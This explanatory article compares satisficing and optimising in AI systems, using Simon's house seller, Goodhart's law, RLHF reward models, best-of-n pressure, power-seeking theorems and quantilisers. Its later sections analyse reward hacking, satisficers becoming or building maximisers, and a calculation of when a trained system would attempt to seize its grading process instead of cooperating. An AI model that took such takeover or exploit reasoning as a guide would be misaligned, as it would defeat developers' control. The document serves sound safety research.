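# Whether learned AI systems satisfice or optimise, and what follows when a flawed measure is pushed hard

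## What satisficing, optimising and overshoot mean

Satisficing means taking the first option that is good enough, whereas optimising means looking for the option that scores highest on some measure. The American economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon drew this distinction in the 1950s to describe how people and businesses make decisions. The distinction matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because engineers build most modern AI systems by adjusting them until they score well on a measure, and that measure rarely captures everything the engineers care about.

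A company that trains a chatbot on its users' ratings might get one that settles for a decent rating or one that seeks the highest possible rating. The two may behave alike most of the time, but they behave differently once flattery starts to earn better ratings than accuracy.

### Simon's house seller

Simon was arguing against the "economic man" of the textbooks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* defines this imaginary agent as one who has complete information about his options, foresees their consequences perfectly, and can work out which option has the highest utility. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) recalled an early case that did not fit this model. In 1934–35 he studied Milwaukee's public playgrounds and found that the two agencies jointly running them disagreed over how to split the money between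 maintenance and play supervision. According to his economics books, the managers should have moved money from one to the other until the last dollar bought as much on either side. They could not do this because nobody could measure what a dollar bought on either side.

Simon set out an alternative to optimising in two papers, published in 1955 and 1956. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) replaces the fine scale of utility with a pay-off that takes only two values, satisfactory or unsatisfactory. Simon's example is a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price, anything above it as satisfactory and anything below it as unsatisfactory. Psychologists call such a boundary the aspiration level.

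Simon himself raised the objection that the seller would surely rather have $25,000 than $16,000, though both are satisfactory. One of his replies is that the seller may never face that choice, because offers can arrive one at a time and the seller may have to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. The rule "accept the first satisfactory offer" then determines which offer he takes, and the search ends there. Chess players do something similar when they play a forced mate without checking whether another move also mates.

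The seller's aspiration level rises when he finds satisfactory offers easily and falls when he finds them scarce. Simon called this principle vague, but it matters in the theory because a falling aspiration eventually makes some offer satisfactory, and a rising one reduces the number of satisfactory offers when there are too many. A disappointed seller can also keep his price and search more widely, for example by advertising in the next town. Simon described the chooser who relies on wider search as the more persistent one.

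The method saves the seller a lot of thought. Simon tried it on two middle-game chess positions, where the next sixteen moves, eight by each side, could be played in roughly 10²⁴ legal ways. Looking for a clearly good move, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each position.

Later researchers have made the account precise enough to program. Wall (2021), in *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing*, simulated managers who examine options one at a time, stop at the first that meets their aspiration level, and adjust both that level and the number of options they are willing to examine. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, reviewed more than sixty years of research and concluded that satisficing typically does worse than optimising when the chooser knows all the outcomes and their probabilities. It can do better when nobody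 can list the outcomes in advance or when the problem is too large to compute.

### The same seller as an optimiser

In an appendix to the 1955 paper, Simon worked out what the seller would do if he wanted the highest expected price. Each day the seller sets an acceptance price. The best price for today equals the amount he can expect to receive if he refuses today's offers and sets all his later prices optimally. If there is a final day on which he is sure to sell, he can work backwards from it to find the best price for each earlier day.

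Suppose, for example, that one offer arrives each day, equally likely to be anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and the seller must sell by the third day. On day three he takes whatever comes, which is $15,000 on average, so on day two he should refuse anything under $15,000. Half the time, the day-two offer is above that line and averages $17,500. The other half, he waits for day three and gets $15,000 on average. At the start of day two he can therefore expect $16,250 on average, which is his acceptance price for day one.

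The calculation requires almost complete knowledge of how likely each offer is on every remaining day. Simon wrote that a seller without that knowledge will start with a high price, watch the offers and adjust it up or down until he receives one he accepts, without calculating any probabilities.

Both sellers take the first offer above a threshold, so a neighbour watching the sale could not tell them apart. They differ in how they set the threshold. Simon granted in his lecture that, in the long run, shifting aspirations might lead to the same choices as optimising with the costs of search included. Economists still dispute whether satisficing is anything more than this kind of optimising.

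An optimiser need not find the best option. A hill-climbing program makes a small change to its current solution, keeps the change if the score goes up and discards it if the score goes down. As Wall pointed out, such a program can get stuck on a minor peak because it never accepts a lower score on the way to a higher peak. It is still an optimiser because it searches for higher scores and has no threshold for a good enough score.

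The measure being optimised may also be the wrong one. For Simon, a manager could satisfice by finding a satisfactory answer for a realistic picture of the world, or by finding the optimal answer for a simplified one. He and his colleagues took the second approach in a method for planning a factory's production. They assumed that all the costs were quadratic, which made the best plan easy to compute, and accepted that the plan would be satisfactory at best in the real factory. A planner who follows this method optimises for the simplified costs. Much of the trouble with flawed measures in AI also involves optimising for a simplification, but it may be one that nobody knowingly chose.

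### Three questions about a trained system

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A program observes its situation and acts, and its environment returns a new situation and a number called the reward. The program's policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training algorithm runs the policy many times and adjusts the weights to make actions that led to higher reward than usual more likely. Engineers commonly freeze the weights when training ends, and from then on the policy runs without receiving any reward.

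People who say that a learned AI system "optimises" may mean that the training process optimises, or that the trained system itself searches for the best option. A third question is whether the system stops once it finds a result that is good enough. The answers to these questions are surprisingly independent of one another.

An optimising process can produce a program that behaves like a satisficer. For example, an estate agency might train a program on a million simulated house sales, with the sale price as the reward. The training optimises, because each adjustment pushes the average price upwards. But the trained program may be only a list of acceptance prices, one for each day. It would then accept the first offer above that day's price, without forecasting later offers or comparing options to find the best one.

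The same simulations might instead produce a network that predicts how buyers will respond, runs through possible counter-offers and delays, and picks the one with the highest forecast price. In that case the trained system also searches. If the agency changes the reward so that any sale above $15,000 earns 1 and everything else earns 0, the network may search as hard as before, but for the surest way to close such a sale. Holding out for $25,000 would earn no extra reward. The network satisfices on price but still optimises its chance of making a sale above $15,000.

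Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, distinguished rational reasoning from rational behaviour, which they noted is easier to assess because people can see it. They also compared several goals that a designer might set for an artificial agent, including perfect rationality, Simon's satisficing and bounded optimality. They considered perfect rationality, in which every action maximises expected utility, unrealistic in most environments. They preferred bounded optimality, which means doing at least as well as any other agent with the same computing resources, though they conceded that it is often hard to attain. A designer who pursues bounded optimality could well end up with a program that satisfices, if stopping early is the best use of a slow computer.

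A record of accepted offers is therefore good evidence of whether the program stops once an offer is good enough, but researchers can't infer much from it about whether the program searches. To find that out, they have to look inside the network or test the program in situations where a fixed list and a forecast would lead to different actions.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is the measure that someone rewards or selects on, and the true value is the thing it stands for. Proxies are hard to avoid. According to Simon, one standard way to make a hard decision manageable is to replace abstract goals with tangible subgoals whose achievement people can observe and measure. In the house sale, the headline price of an offer is a proxy, and the true value is the money that reaches the seller's bank account.

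Goodhart's law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in 1975, in a discussion of monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities try to use it for control. The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, covers several different mechanisms. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four of them in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), and the house sale can illustrate each.

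- Regressional: the proxy equals the true value plus some error, so selecting a high score also selects a lucky error. The highest of thirty offers probably comes from a buyer who has overestimated the house and will ask for a reduction after the survey.
- Extremal: the proxy tracks the true value over the ordinary range and fails far outside it. An offer at twice the going rate is more likely to be a fraud than a bargain.
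- Causal: the proxy and the true value go together without the proxy producing the true value. Attractive houses draw many viewings and high prices, but a seller who fills the diary with his friends' visits will not get a better price.
- Adversarial: other people learn what the proxy is and exploit it. Buyers who know that the seller looks only at the headline price bid high and haggle after he has turned everyone else away.

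A Goodhart failure is any loss of true value that comes from selecting on a proxy. The loss may be mild. Suppose the proxy is the true value plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. An option that scores four points above average on the proxy can be expected to be two points above average in true value. That is half the measured gain, but a higher score still predicts a higher true value, however high the scores go.

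Overshoot, which is worse, means pushing a proxy past the point where the true value peaks, so that more proxy brings less value. In the seller's case, suppose a sale that collapses is worth nothing. Offers of $15,000 go through 95 per cent of the time, offers of $17,000 go through 90 per cent of the time, and offers of $20,000, which come mostly from people without the funds, go through 40 per cent of the time. The expected receipts are then $14,250, $15,300 and $8,000. Preferring higher offers helps the seller up to some point around $17,000, then costs him money even though the proxy keeps rising.

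### Learned proxies

A programmer can write the reward for a board game in one line of code, such as one point for a win, but nobody can do this for a helpful answer. Developers therefore train a separate network, the reward model, to predict human judgement. Raters read two answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and training adjusts the scores until the gaps between them fit the raters' choices. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))). Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a two-point lead for A gives about 88 per cent. The score is a proxy for the raters' choices, which are themselves a proxy for what is good for the user.

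Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses this score as its reward. Developers begin with a language model, a network that has learned to continue text, and usually train it further on example answers. They treat the model as the policy and its answers as the actions, and adjust its weights so that answers with high scores become more likely. Most versions subtract a penalty that grows as the model's answers drift from those it gave before this adjustment, because developers trust the reward model only for answers roughly like those the raters saw. That drift is also the usual measure of how hard the training has pushed.

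### Measuring the push

Researchers define optimisation pressure as the distance that selection on a proxy has moved behaviour from the base distribution, which is the spread of outputs before any such selection. They do not measure it in the proxy's own units because those are arbitrary, and a ten-point gain may mean a much larger change on one reward model than on another.

The common measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Draw an output from the new distribution P, work out how many times likelier it is under P than under the old distribution Q, and take the logarithm of that ratio. The average over many draws is the KL divergence:

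KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

With natural logarithms, the unit of divergence is the nat. Identical distributions have a divergence of 0 nats. If a fair coin is changed so that it lands heads 90 per cent of the time, the divergence is 0.37 nats. If it is changed to land heads every time, the divergence is 0.69 nats.

The simplest way to apply a known amount of pressure is best-of-n: draw n outputs from a model and keep the one the proxy scores highest. Nobody changes the model's weights, and n acts as the dial. The distance from the base distribution has a standard bound:

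KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

To derive the formula, we rank every possible output by its proxy score and define u as the share of the base distribution that scores lower than a given output. A single draw is equally likely to land at any u between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 everywhere. The best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1), which is concentrated near u = 1. The logarithm of the ratio of the second density to the first, averaged over the best-of-n outputs, is log n − (n − 1)/n.

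The formula gives 1.40 nats for n = 10, 3.62 for n = 100 and 5.91 for n = 1000. A quantiliser, which picks at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution, reaches the same 5.91 nats when q is about 1 in 368. The formula is exact when no two outputs tie and no single output has noticeable probability; otherwise it gives an upper bound. For example, a model with only two equally likely answers can move at most 0.69 nats, even with a thousand draws.

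Increasing the pressure from best-of-n quickly takes a lot of compute, since each doubling of n adds at most about 0.69 nats of KL divergence from the base policy. Reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000 draws for every answer. Reinforcement learning can reach the same divergence by changing the weights, with most of the compute spent in training. The two methods may still produce different policies. KL divergence measures how far the outputs have moved but not in which direction, so two policies at an equal distance from the base can have quite different proxy scores and true values.

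## Whether satisficing is a distinct and stable way of choosing

An economist might say that Simon's house seller is optimising after all, because looking for a better offer takes time and money. If every satisficer is an optimiser of something, then calling an AI system one or the other is only a choice of words. Satisficing may also be unstable, because a program that begins by settling for enough might rewrite itself as an optimiser or build one.

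### Counting the cost of search

Suppose the seller has no deadline, and each further offer costs him an amount c in upkeep and lost interest. At his best acceptance price r, the expected gain from one more offer equals its cost:

c = E[max(X − r, 0)]

Here X is the next offer, and E is the average over all the offers he might get. If offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, the right-hand side equals (20,000 − r)²/20,000. A seller who pays $200 for each further offer should then hold out for at least $18,000. If each further offer costs $1,250, the minimum falls to $15,000, the same minimum that Simon's seller set without any calculation.

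An economist who sees only the sales can explain any threshold in that range by choosing a suitable cost, even if the seller doesn't know the formula. Milton Friedman argued in 1953, in a passage that Artinger and colleagues quote, that a theory's assumptions are never realistic and that what matters is whether its predictions are accurate enough.

Simon wanted to explain how people decide as well as what they choose, and the two sellers do behave differently when the market changes. Suppose nobody will now pay more than $17,000. An optimiser who still believes in the old range of offers holds out for $18,000, pays $200 each time he seeks an offer, and never sells. A satisficer who also starts at $18,000 but lowers his price after a run of poor offers finds a buyer. A more careful optimiser would have allowed for a weaker market, but he would need a probability for every way the market might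 change.

Often nobody has those probabilities. Artinger and colleagues call a problem well-defined if the chooser knows every option, every possible state of the world, and every consequence. The stopping formula requires all of this as well as the probabilities. It also requires a problem small enough to solve, which rules out chess, with its roughly 10¹²⁰ possible games. Leonard Savage, whose 1954 axioms underlie much of modern decision theory, excluded such intractable problems from the theory. He also excluded decisions like planning a picnic, where things may happen that nobody could have listed beforehand.

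Simon's chooser can also decide without trading off the things he cares about against each other. A house buyer may set an aspiration level for each of price, floor size and location, and take the first house that meets all three. An optimiser has to decide how many extra square metres make up for a longer commute. An economist can construct such a rate afterwards to fit the purchase, even though the buyer never used one.

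### Choosing the program instead of the act

The effort of searching is even harder to account for when the search consists of thinking. Savage imagined someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π. Expected utility theory requires him to act on everything that follows from what he knows, including the digit, so he ought to compute it even if computing it costs more than the prize. In a draft quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Savage asked whether the theory could take this cost into account. He suspected that this would lead to paradox but could not prove it.

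The statistician I. J. Good tried to account for the time spent choosing a move. Under his "type II rationality", a chess program examines whichever sequence of positions leads it to the best move in the time allowed. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) notes that deciding which positions to examine also takes time, and is often harder than choosing the move. Ignoring the time is no better, because the program may then take 10⁵⁰ times too long to find the right move.

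Their way out is to stop asking for the best act, or the best train of thought, and to ask for the best program. Take a machine M, the set L of all programs that it can run, and an environment E. Let V measure how well the machine does in that environment when it runs a given program l. The bounded-optimal program is then

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all l in L

The designer does the optimising once, before the program runs. The program doesn't have to calculate at every step whether more computation is worthwhile, because V already reflects any time it wastes. Russell and Subramanian showed how to construct such programs for a simple class of machines and illustrated the method with a model of an automated mail-sorting plant.

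Some researchers thought satisficing useful for describing real decision-makers but too narrow as a method for designing artificial ones. Simon's followers could calculate the best aspiration level for some problems, but they always assumed an agent that deliberated until it found an option that met that level. A designer who may choose any program might do better with a lookup table or a forecast that looks only a few steps ahead.

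This also limits what the economist's reduction can establish about a trained network, which may contain a fixed stopping rule and no estimate of the drawbacks of searching. If delay later matters less, an optimiser that weighs those drawbacks will search for longer, but a network with a fixed rule will stop at the same point as before.

### Four agents and a gamble

The other reduction rewrites the goal, as the estate agency did when it changed the reward to 1 for any sale above $15,000 and 0 for everything else. An agent that maximises this utility's expected value picks the option most likely to reach the aspiration level. Unlike Simon's chooser, it does not stop at the first satisfactory option. If it finds a plan with a 95 per cent chance of success, it still prefers one with a 99 per cent chance.

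The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong describes a different kind of satisficer in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). His maximiser always takes the option with the highest expected utility, while for his satisficer, reaching a set level of expected utility is enough. In his example, the satisficer's utility is the number of paperclips it makes and its target is 9. It can stop when it is 90 per cent sure of having made ten, since 0.9 × 10 = 9.

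Commenters on the post noticed that they did not all mean the same thing by "satisficer". One proposed a test in which the agent chooses between nine paperclips for certain and a gamble that yields 10¹⁰¹ paperclips with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and otherwise nothing. The gamble will almost certainly fail, but its expected yield is ten paperclips.

| Agent | Rule | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | Highest expected number of paperclips | The gamble |
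| Armstrong's satisficer | Any option with an expected number of at least 9 | Either |
| Capped maximiser | Highest expected value of min(paperclips, 9) | Nine for certain |
| Simon's satisficer | The first option it finds acceptable | Depends on the order of search and on how it judges gambles |

Armstrong's satisficer may take the gamble because a tiny chance of a vast success can raise the average enough to make up for near-certain failure. The rule also allows plans that are drastic without being risky. Melting down a city's cars to make a million paperclips meets a target of 9, as does buying a box of ten, and nothing in the rule counts against melting down the cars.

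A cap on utility removes the long-shot gamble but gives the agent a reason to keep checking its work indefinitely. Suppose a capped maximiser has made its nine paperclips and puts the chance of a miscount at 1 per cent. A recount cuts this to 0.1 per cent, and another to 0.01 per cent. The gains shrink but never reach zero, and since extra paperclips add no utility, the agent has no better use for its time. Armstrong gave this repeated counting as a reason to put the target on expected utility instead. A designer could penalise each recount, but would also have to penalise everything else the agent might do to make sure it has nine, such as locking people out of the room.

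The discussion under the post raised another problem. Suppose the agent must reach its target and then never let its expected utility fall below that target. Once it gets there, it can comply by blinding itself or switching itself off, because it then receives no information that could lower its expected utility.

### Whether a satisficer turns into a maximiser

Armstrong argued in four steps that a satisficer able to rewrite its own code can easily reach its target by becoming a maximiser.

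1. A maximiser of utility U takes the option with the highest expected U at every decision, and a satisficer sometimes takes another. So E[U], given that a maximiser of U exists, is at least as high as E[U] given a satisficer in its place.
2. If the satisficer has a strategy that would reach its target, it can also reach the target by turning itself into a maximiser and leaving the strategy to that.
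3. The strategy may be complicated and the rewriting simple, in which case rewriting is the easier route.
4. Unless the designers have very carefully ruled out this route and its variants, they should expect a satisficer to be as dangerous as a maximiser.

He allowed for an exception to the first step in cases where other agents specifically punish maximisers. One commenter expanded on this, arguing that an attempt to take over the world would provoke opposition and might fail, so a satisficer might do better by making modest demands that others are willing to meet.

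The steps show that a satisficer may rewrite itself as a maximiser, but not that it must, and an agent that already expects to reach its target gains nothing by changing. A commenter called BruceyB gave an example in which a satisficer does gain. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, enters a game show that opens with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses those, she gets ten. Sally knows that she will accept the nine, because nine meets her target. Her expected prize is therefore ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximiser she would refuse the nine, so she rewrites herself as one to raise her expected prize to ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, which meets her target.

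Sally's trouble comes from choosing one move at a time. If she could settle on a whole plan before the show, she would plan to refuse the nine and carry out the plan without rewriting anything. Armstrong welcomed the example and concluded that a satisficer that chooses whole plans would often behave as a maximiser already. Another commenter thought this overstated the case, because such an agent still picks in its old way when several plans reach the target.

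The example also works only if Sally's target is for expected utility. If ten paperclips are worth no more to her than nine, her expected utility is 8.5 whether she changes or not. One commenter described an agent that scores 1 when its expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. This agent has good reason not to become a paperclip maximiser, because a maximiser would push the expected number far past 11. Armstrong replied that agents like these are maximisers with a bounded utility, and that the disagreement was about words.

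Armstrong was right about the capped agent, but the agent with the band from 8 to 11 is different. It scores 1 when the expected number of paperclips falls within the band and 0 otherwise. Five paperclips for certain score 0, and so do fifteen, but a coin toss between five and fifteen scores 1 because its expected number is ten. No maximiser of expected utility can value a coin toss above both of its outcomes, so this agent is not one. Armstrong wrote in 2017 about agents that are not maximisers and do not turn into them, and researchers have since built reinforcement learners that aim at a set level of reward. Such an agent can still take extreme actions, because seizing a factory to make exactly ten paperclips also falls within the band.

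For Simon's satisficer, the third step requires the search to find self-rewriting before it finds an ordinary way to get nine paperclips. That could happen on a very hard task, but there is little reason to expect it when the agent can buy a box of ten.

A satisficer can also build a maximiser as a helper without changing its own code. One commenter thought this was the real problem, since building a maximiser that gathers resources is often a simple and effective way to reach a target. The helper may keep running unsupervised after the satisficer has reached its target.

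### Which of the acceptable options

A target rules out some options but doesn't determine which of the rest to choose. A maximiser has the same difficulty when two options tie for best, but that rarely happens. A satisficer may face thousands of acceptable options at once. Armstrong came to see this as the real problem with satisficers. An agent whose target is to get a table at a full restaurant might wait for a cancellation, bribe the head waiter, or break into the booking system and delete someone's reservation. All three reach the target, so designers who want the least intrusive one have to build in that preference.

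One of Armstrong's commenters suggested that an agent with hundreds of targets, covering much of what people care about, would struggle to find a plan that met them all and still did great harm. The reply was that two targets, N₁ for U₁ and N₂ for U₂, amount to a single target of zero for min(U₁ − N₁, U₂ − N₂). The single target is stricter, because the average of the smaller of two numbers can be lower than either average. Even so, combining the targets does not refute the point about harm, because the combined target still excludes plans that a single narrow one would allow.

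In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) modelled a satisficer that picks at random, with equal odds, among all the options whose expected utility reaches the threshold. They asked whether such an agent tends to seek power, meaning that it moves to positions from which it can still reach many different outcomes.

Their example comes from the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end up with a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these three endings. A satisficer with a threshold of 3 always survives in the two cases where death is worth 0. In the other four, death and one of the fruits both meet the threshold, and he picks each half the time, so survival and death are equally likely. An optimiser survives in four cases and dies in two.

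The general theorem covers satisficers, optimisers, agents that minimise utility, agents that pick the best of a few random options, and quantilisers that draw from a uniform base distribution. Let A be a small set of outcomes and B a larger one. Among the rearrangements of any given utility function, those that make the agent favour B outnumber those that make it favour A by at least n to 1. The result holds under these conditions:

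- B contains n copies of A, which means that n different swaps of outcomes each turn A into a part of B, without disturbing the other copies or changing the overall set of options.
- The agent's choice depends only on the expected utilities of the options, and not on what the options are.
- Every rearrangement of the utility function counts as a possible one.

The property that matters is retargetability, Turner and Tadepalli's term for whether someone can redirect an agent's choice by changing its utilities. A Pac-Man who runs into the ghost whatever his utilities are is not retargetable. They argued that better training methods are more retargetable. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an early learning algorithm called DQN never gets out of the first room, so no change to the rewards they considered can send it elsewhere. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, could probably go wherever it was rewarded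 for going. They called extending this argument to powerful real-world agents speculation, and wrote that their results do not prove that anyone will build an AI that seeks power over the world.

The theorem covers satisficers too, but this result depends heavily on the random choice. Turner, in a post also titled *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power*, listed satisficers among the designs it covers with the proviso "as I formalized them". Simon's satisficer considers its options in some order, and the order can reverse the outcome. If Pac-Man considers the ghost first and takes the first ending worth at least 3, he dies in four of the six cases. For the same reason, a satisficer that thinks of ordinary, harmless plans first would tend not to seek power. Its safety would then depend on where its plans come from. A quantiliser makes that dependence explicit by drawing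 from a stated base distribution.

Counting rearrangements is also a weak guide to what a particular agent will do. In the Pac-Man example, the satisficer and the optimiser both die a third of the time on average over the six cases, because there are two fruits and one ghost. A player who ignores utilities and picks an ending blindly dies just as often.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) raised a similar objection to the 2021 theorem by Turner and colleagues on which the later result builds. He argued that an agent acts on the values it has, so how it would behave under rearranged values is little evidence of what it will do. To show the problem with counting states, he replaced the state in which an agent is shut down with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most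 utility functions favour going there, so designers could make agents safe by adding it to their environment. But if a sensible agent would treat all of Dreamland as one dull place, the number of states is also a poor guide to whether agents would avoid shutdown.

Thorstad also distinguished the claim that power would help an agent reach its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue power. Money would help him reach many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he cares about other things too. The objection seems fair for real agents. The theorem gives a reason not to rely on a threshold alone for safety, but predicting what trained satisficers will do would require evidence about the values and search habits that training produces.

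### Giving an AI enough

Some AI safety researchers think the idea of having enough could help make AI systems safer. Training may leave a system with an unintended but easily satisfied drive, such as a drive to get high marks from whatever grades its work. Developers could guarantee it nearly full marks on every task unless they catch it undermining their control, and add a small bonus for good work. The system would then have little to gain from cheating or seizing the grading process.

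Suppose full marks are worth 1 to the system and, in the bargain, the developers guarantee it a share s of them. The system believes with probability c that the developers will keep their word. An attempt to seize control brings full marks if it succeeds, which has probability p, but nothing if it fails. Cooperating is better as long as p is less than s × c. With s = 0.99 and c = 0.9, the system should cooperate unless its chance of success exceeds 89 per cent. If honest work earned it only 0.4, a 41 per cent chance would be enough to make seizing control the better choice.

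The bargain does not require a satisficer in Simon's sense, because a maximiser with a capped utility would also accept it, though only while cooperation was the more reliable way to reach the cap. As the system became more capable, p would rise towards 1 and eventually exceed s × c, so the arrangement could work for a limited period at best.

It also assumes that the drive levels off. If control were worth 100 to the system instead of 1, a chance of success of just under 1 per cent would justify the attempt. The level must stay fixed too. Simon's seller raises his aspirations when satisfactory offers come easily, and further training might likewise raise the level for a system that gets nearly full marks every time. If the system also has a hidden ambition that no small reward can satisfy, satisfying the other drive may leave the ambition with more influence over what the system does.

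A system that has enough may stop trying, and the bonus is there to prevent this. But the more marks developers reserve for the bonus, the smaller the guaranteed share, and the more the system can gain by cheating.

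## What each model predicts when a flawed measure is pushed hard

A satisficer and an optimiser can get very different results from the same flawed proxy. How different depends on how many options each examines and how many of the high-scoring options are bad. A small example with made-up numbers is enough to calculate both results.

### One exploit in a thousand

Suppose a system draws options at random. An ordinary option has a true value V and a proxy score P = V + E, where E is the proxy's error. V and E are independent, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One option in 1000 is an exploit, which scores 100 on the proxy but has a true value of −50.

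The optimiser draws 1000 options and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Any exploit in the sample beats every ordinary option, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. In the other 37 per cent of cases, the optimiser keeps the best ordinary option. The highest of 1000 draws from a bell curve lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation of P is √2, so the winning score averages 4.58. Half of this is true value, because V and E are equally spread out. The optimiser's expected true value is therefore

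0.632 × (−50) + 0.368 × 2.29 ≈ −30.8

The satisficer draws one option at a time and accepts the first with a proxy score of at least 2. An ordinary option scores that high 7.87 per cent of the time and an exploit always does, so the chance of stopping at any draw is 0.999 × 0.0787 + 0.001 = 0.0796. The satisficer needs 1/0.0796 ≈ 12.6 draws on average, and 0.001/0.0796 ≈ 1.3 per cent of the options it accepts are exploits. The ordinary options it accepts have an average proxy score of 2.64 and thus an average true value of 1.32. Its expected true value is

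0.987 × 1.32 + 0.013 × (−50) ≈ 0.7

Without exploits, the optimiser would do better, by 2.29 to 1.32, so a designer who is sure that the proxy has none should prefer the optimiser. The table gives results for other thresholds and sample sizes, with exploits included.

| Rule | Average number of draws | Share of choices that are exploits | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 | 10 | 1% | 0.6 |
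| Best of 100 | 100 | 10% | −3.2 |
| Best of 1000 | 1000 | 63% | −31 |
| First with P ≥ 1 | 4 | 0.4% | 0.7 |
| First with P ≥ 2 | 13 | 1.3% | 0.7 |
| First with P ≥ 3 | 56 | 6% | −1.1 |
| First with P ≥ 4 | 300 | 30% | −13 |
| First with P ≥ 6 | 989 | 99% | −49 |

The satisficer with a threshold of 6 does worse than the optimiser with 1000 draws. Only about 11 ordinary options in a million score 6 or more, compared with 1000 exploits in a million, so almost every option the satisficer accepts is an exploit. The optimiser stops after 1000 draws and has a 37 per cent chance of never drawing an exploit, whereas this satisficer keeps drawing until an option scores 6 or more.

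Both kinds of chooser run a risk of about 0.1 per cent for each option they examine, as long as they examine few. An optimiser with only 13 draws would pick an exploit 1.3 per cent of the time, just like the satisficer with a threshold of 2, and the expected true value of its choice would be about 0.5. The satisficer is safer than best-of-1000 only because its modest threshold ends the search early. With a faster computer, the satisficer would still stop after about 13 draws, but an optimiser would use the extra speed to examine more options.

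A modest threshold also reliably avoids exploits only if they are rare in the base distribution. If 5 per cent of the options were exploits instead of 0.1 per cent, the satisficer with a threshold of 2 would pick one 40 per cent of the time, and its expected true value would fall to about −19.

### The satisficer as a quantiliser

This satisficer is a quantiliser. It takes the first option that scores at least 2, so each option above the threshold keeps its relative frequency in the base distribution. This is equivalent to picking at random from the top 8 per cent (q = 0.0796). A higher threshold means a smaller q.

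Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, proposed quantilisers in 2015. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents them as a way of making satisficing precise. A quantiliser's base distribution might be the actions a person could take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. A quantiliser used to reduce cancer rates would then rarely choose a plan that makes people die of something else first, however well the plan scores, because people rarely do such things.

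Taylor proved a limit on the harm a quantiliser can do. Let D(a) be the probability of option a in the base distribution, Q(a) the probability that the quantiliser picks it, and c(a) a cost that the proxy leaves out and that is never negative. Then

E_Q[c] ≤ (1/q) × E_D[c]

The quantiliser's expected cost is at most 1/q times the expected cost of drawing from the base distribution. For example, if it picks from the top tenth, its expected cost is at most ten times as high.

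1. The options in the top fraction have a total probability of q under the base distribution. The quantiliser divides their probabilities by q so that they add up to 1, and gives every other option a probability of 0.
2. So Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every option. An option that straddles the cut-off keeps only part of its probability, so the inequality holds for it too.
3. Multiplying both sides by c(a), which is never negative, and adding up over all the options gives the bound.

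In the worked example, suppose an exploit causes 50 units of harm and everything else causes none. The base distribution then causes 0.05 units of harm on average. With a threshold of 2, the bound is 0.05/0.0796 ≈ 0.63, which equals the satisficer's average harm from exploits because every exploit scores above the threshold. With a threshold of 6, the bound rises to 49.5, almost the full harm of an exploit, so it gives hardly any protection.

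Taylor also showed that no strategy with the same limit on Q(a)/D(a) achieves a higher expected proxy score than a quantiliser. A quantiliser already gives the highest-scoring options as much probability as the limit allows. A strategy that exceeds the limit for any option loses the guarantee, because all the hidden cost might lie on that option.

A quantiliser limits how much more likely each option can become, whereas KL divergence is an average over the options chosen. Best-of-1000 and a quantiliser with q = 1/368 have the same KL divergence from the base distribution, but in the example the quantiliser picks an exploit only 37 per cent of the time, because it makes no option more than 368 times as likely. Best-of-1000 makes exploits 632 times as likely and picks one 63 per cent of the time.

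### Where the guarantee fails

The bound compares the quantiliser with its own base distribution, so it guarantees little if that distribution isn't benign. The order of search matters here, as it did for Pac-Man. A satisficer that always comes to an exploit first takes it every time, 1000 times as often as a random draw would. A capable system might generate plans by searching for what would score highest, then stop at the first acceptable one. Its stopping rule would make it a satisficer, but the plans it considered would be much more dangerous.

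Repeated choices are another difficulty. If the satisficer with a threshold of 2 chooses 100 times, the chance that it picks at least one exploit is 72 per cent, against 10 per cent for someone choosing at random. One may be enough if the damage is permanent. Choices that are harmless individually can also cause harm together, as when a trader buys a little of the same stock every day until he corners the market. Drawing each of ten choices from the top tenth can make a particular sequence 10¹⁰ times as likely as it would be if they were chosen at random. According to MIRI, Taylor herself showed that ordinary quantilisers do poorly in repeated games.

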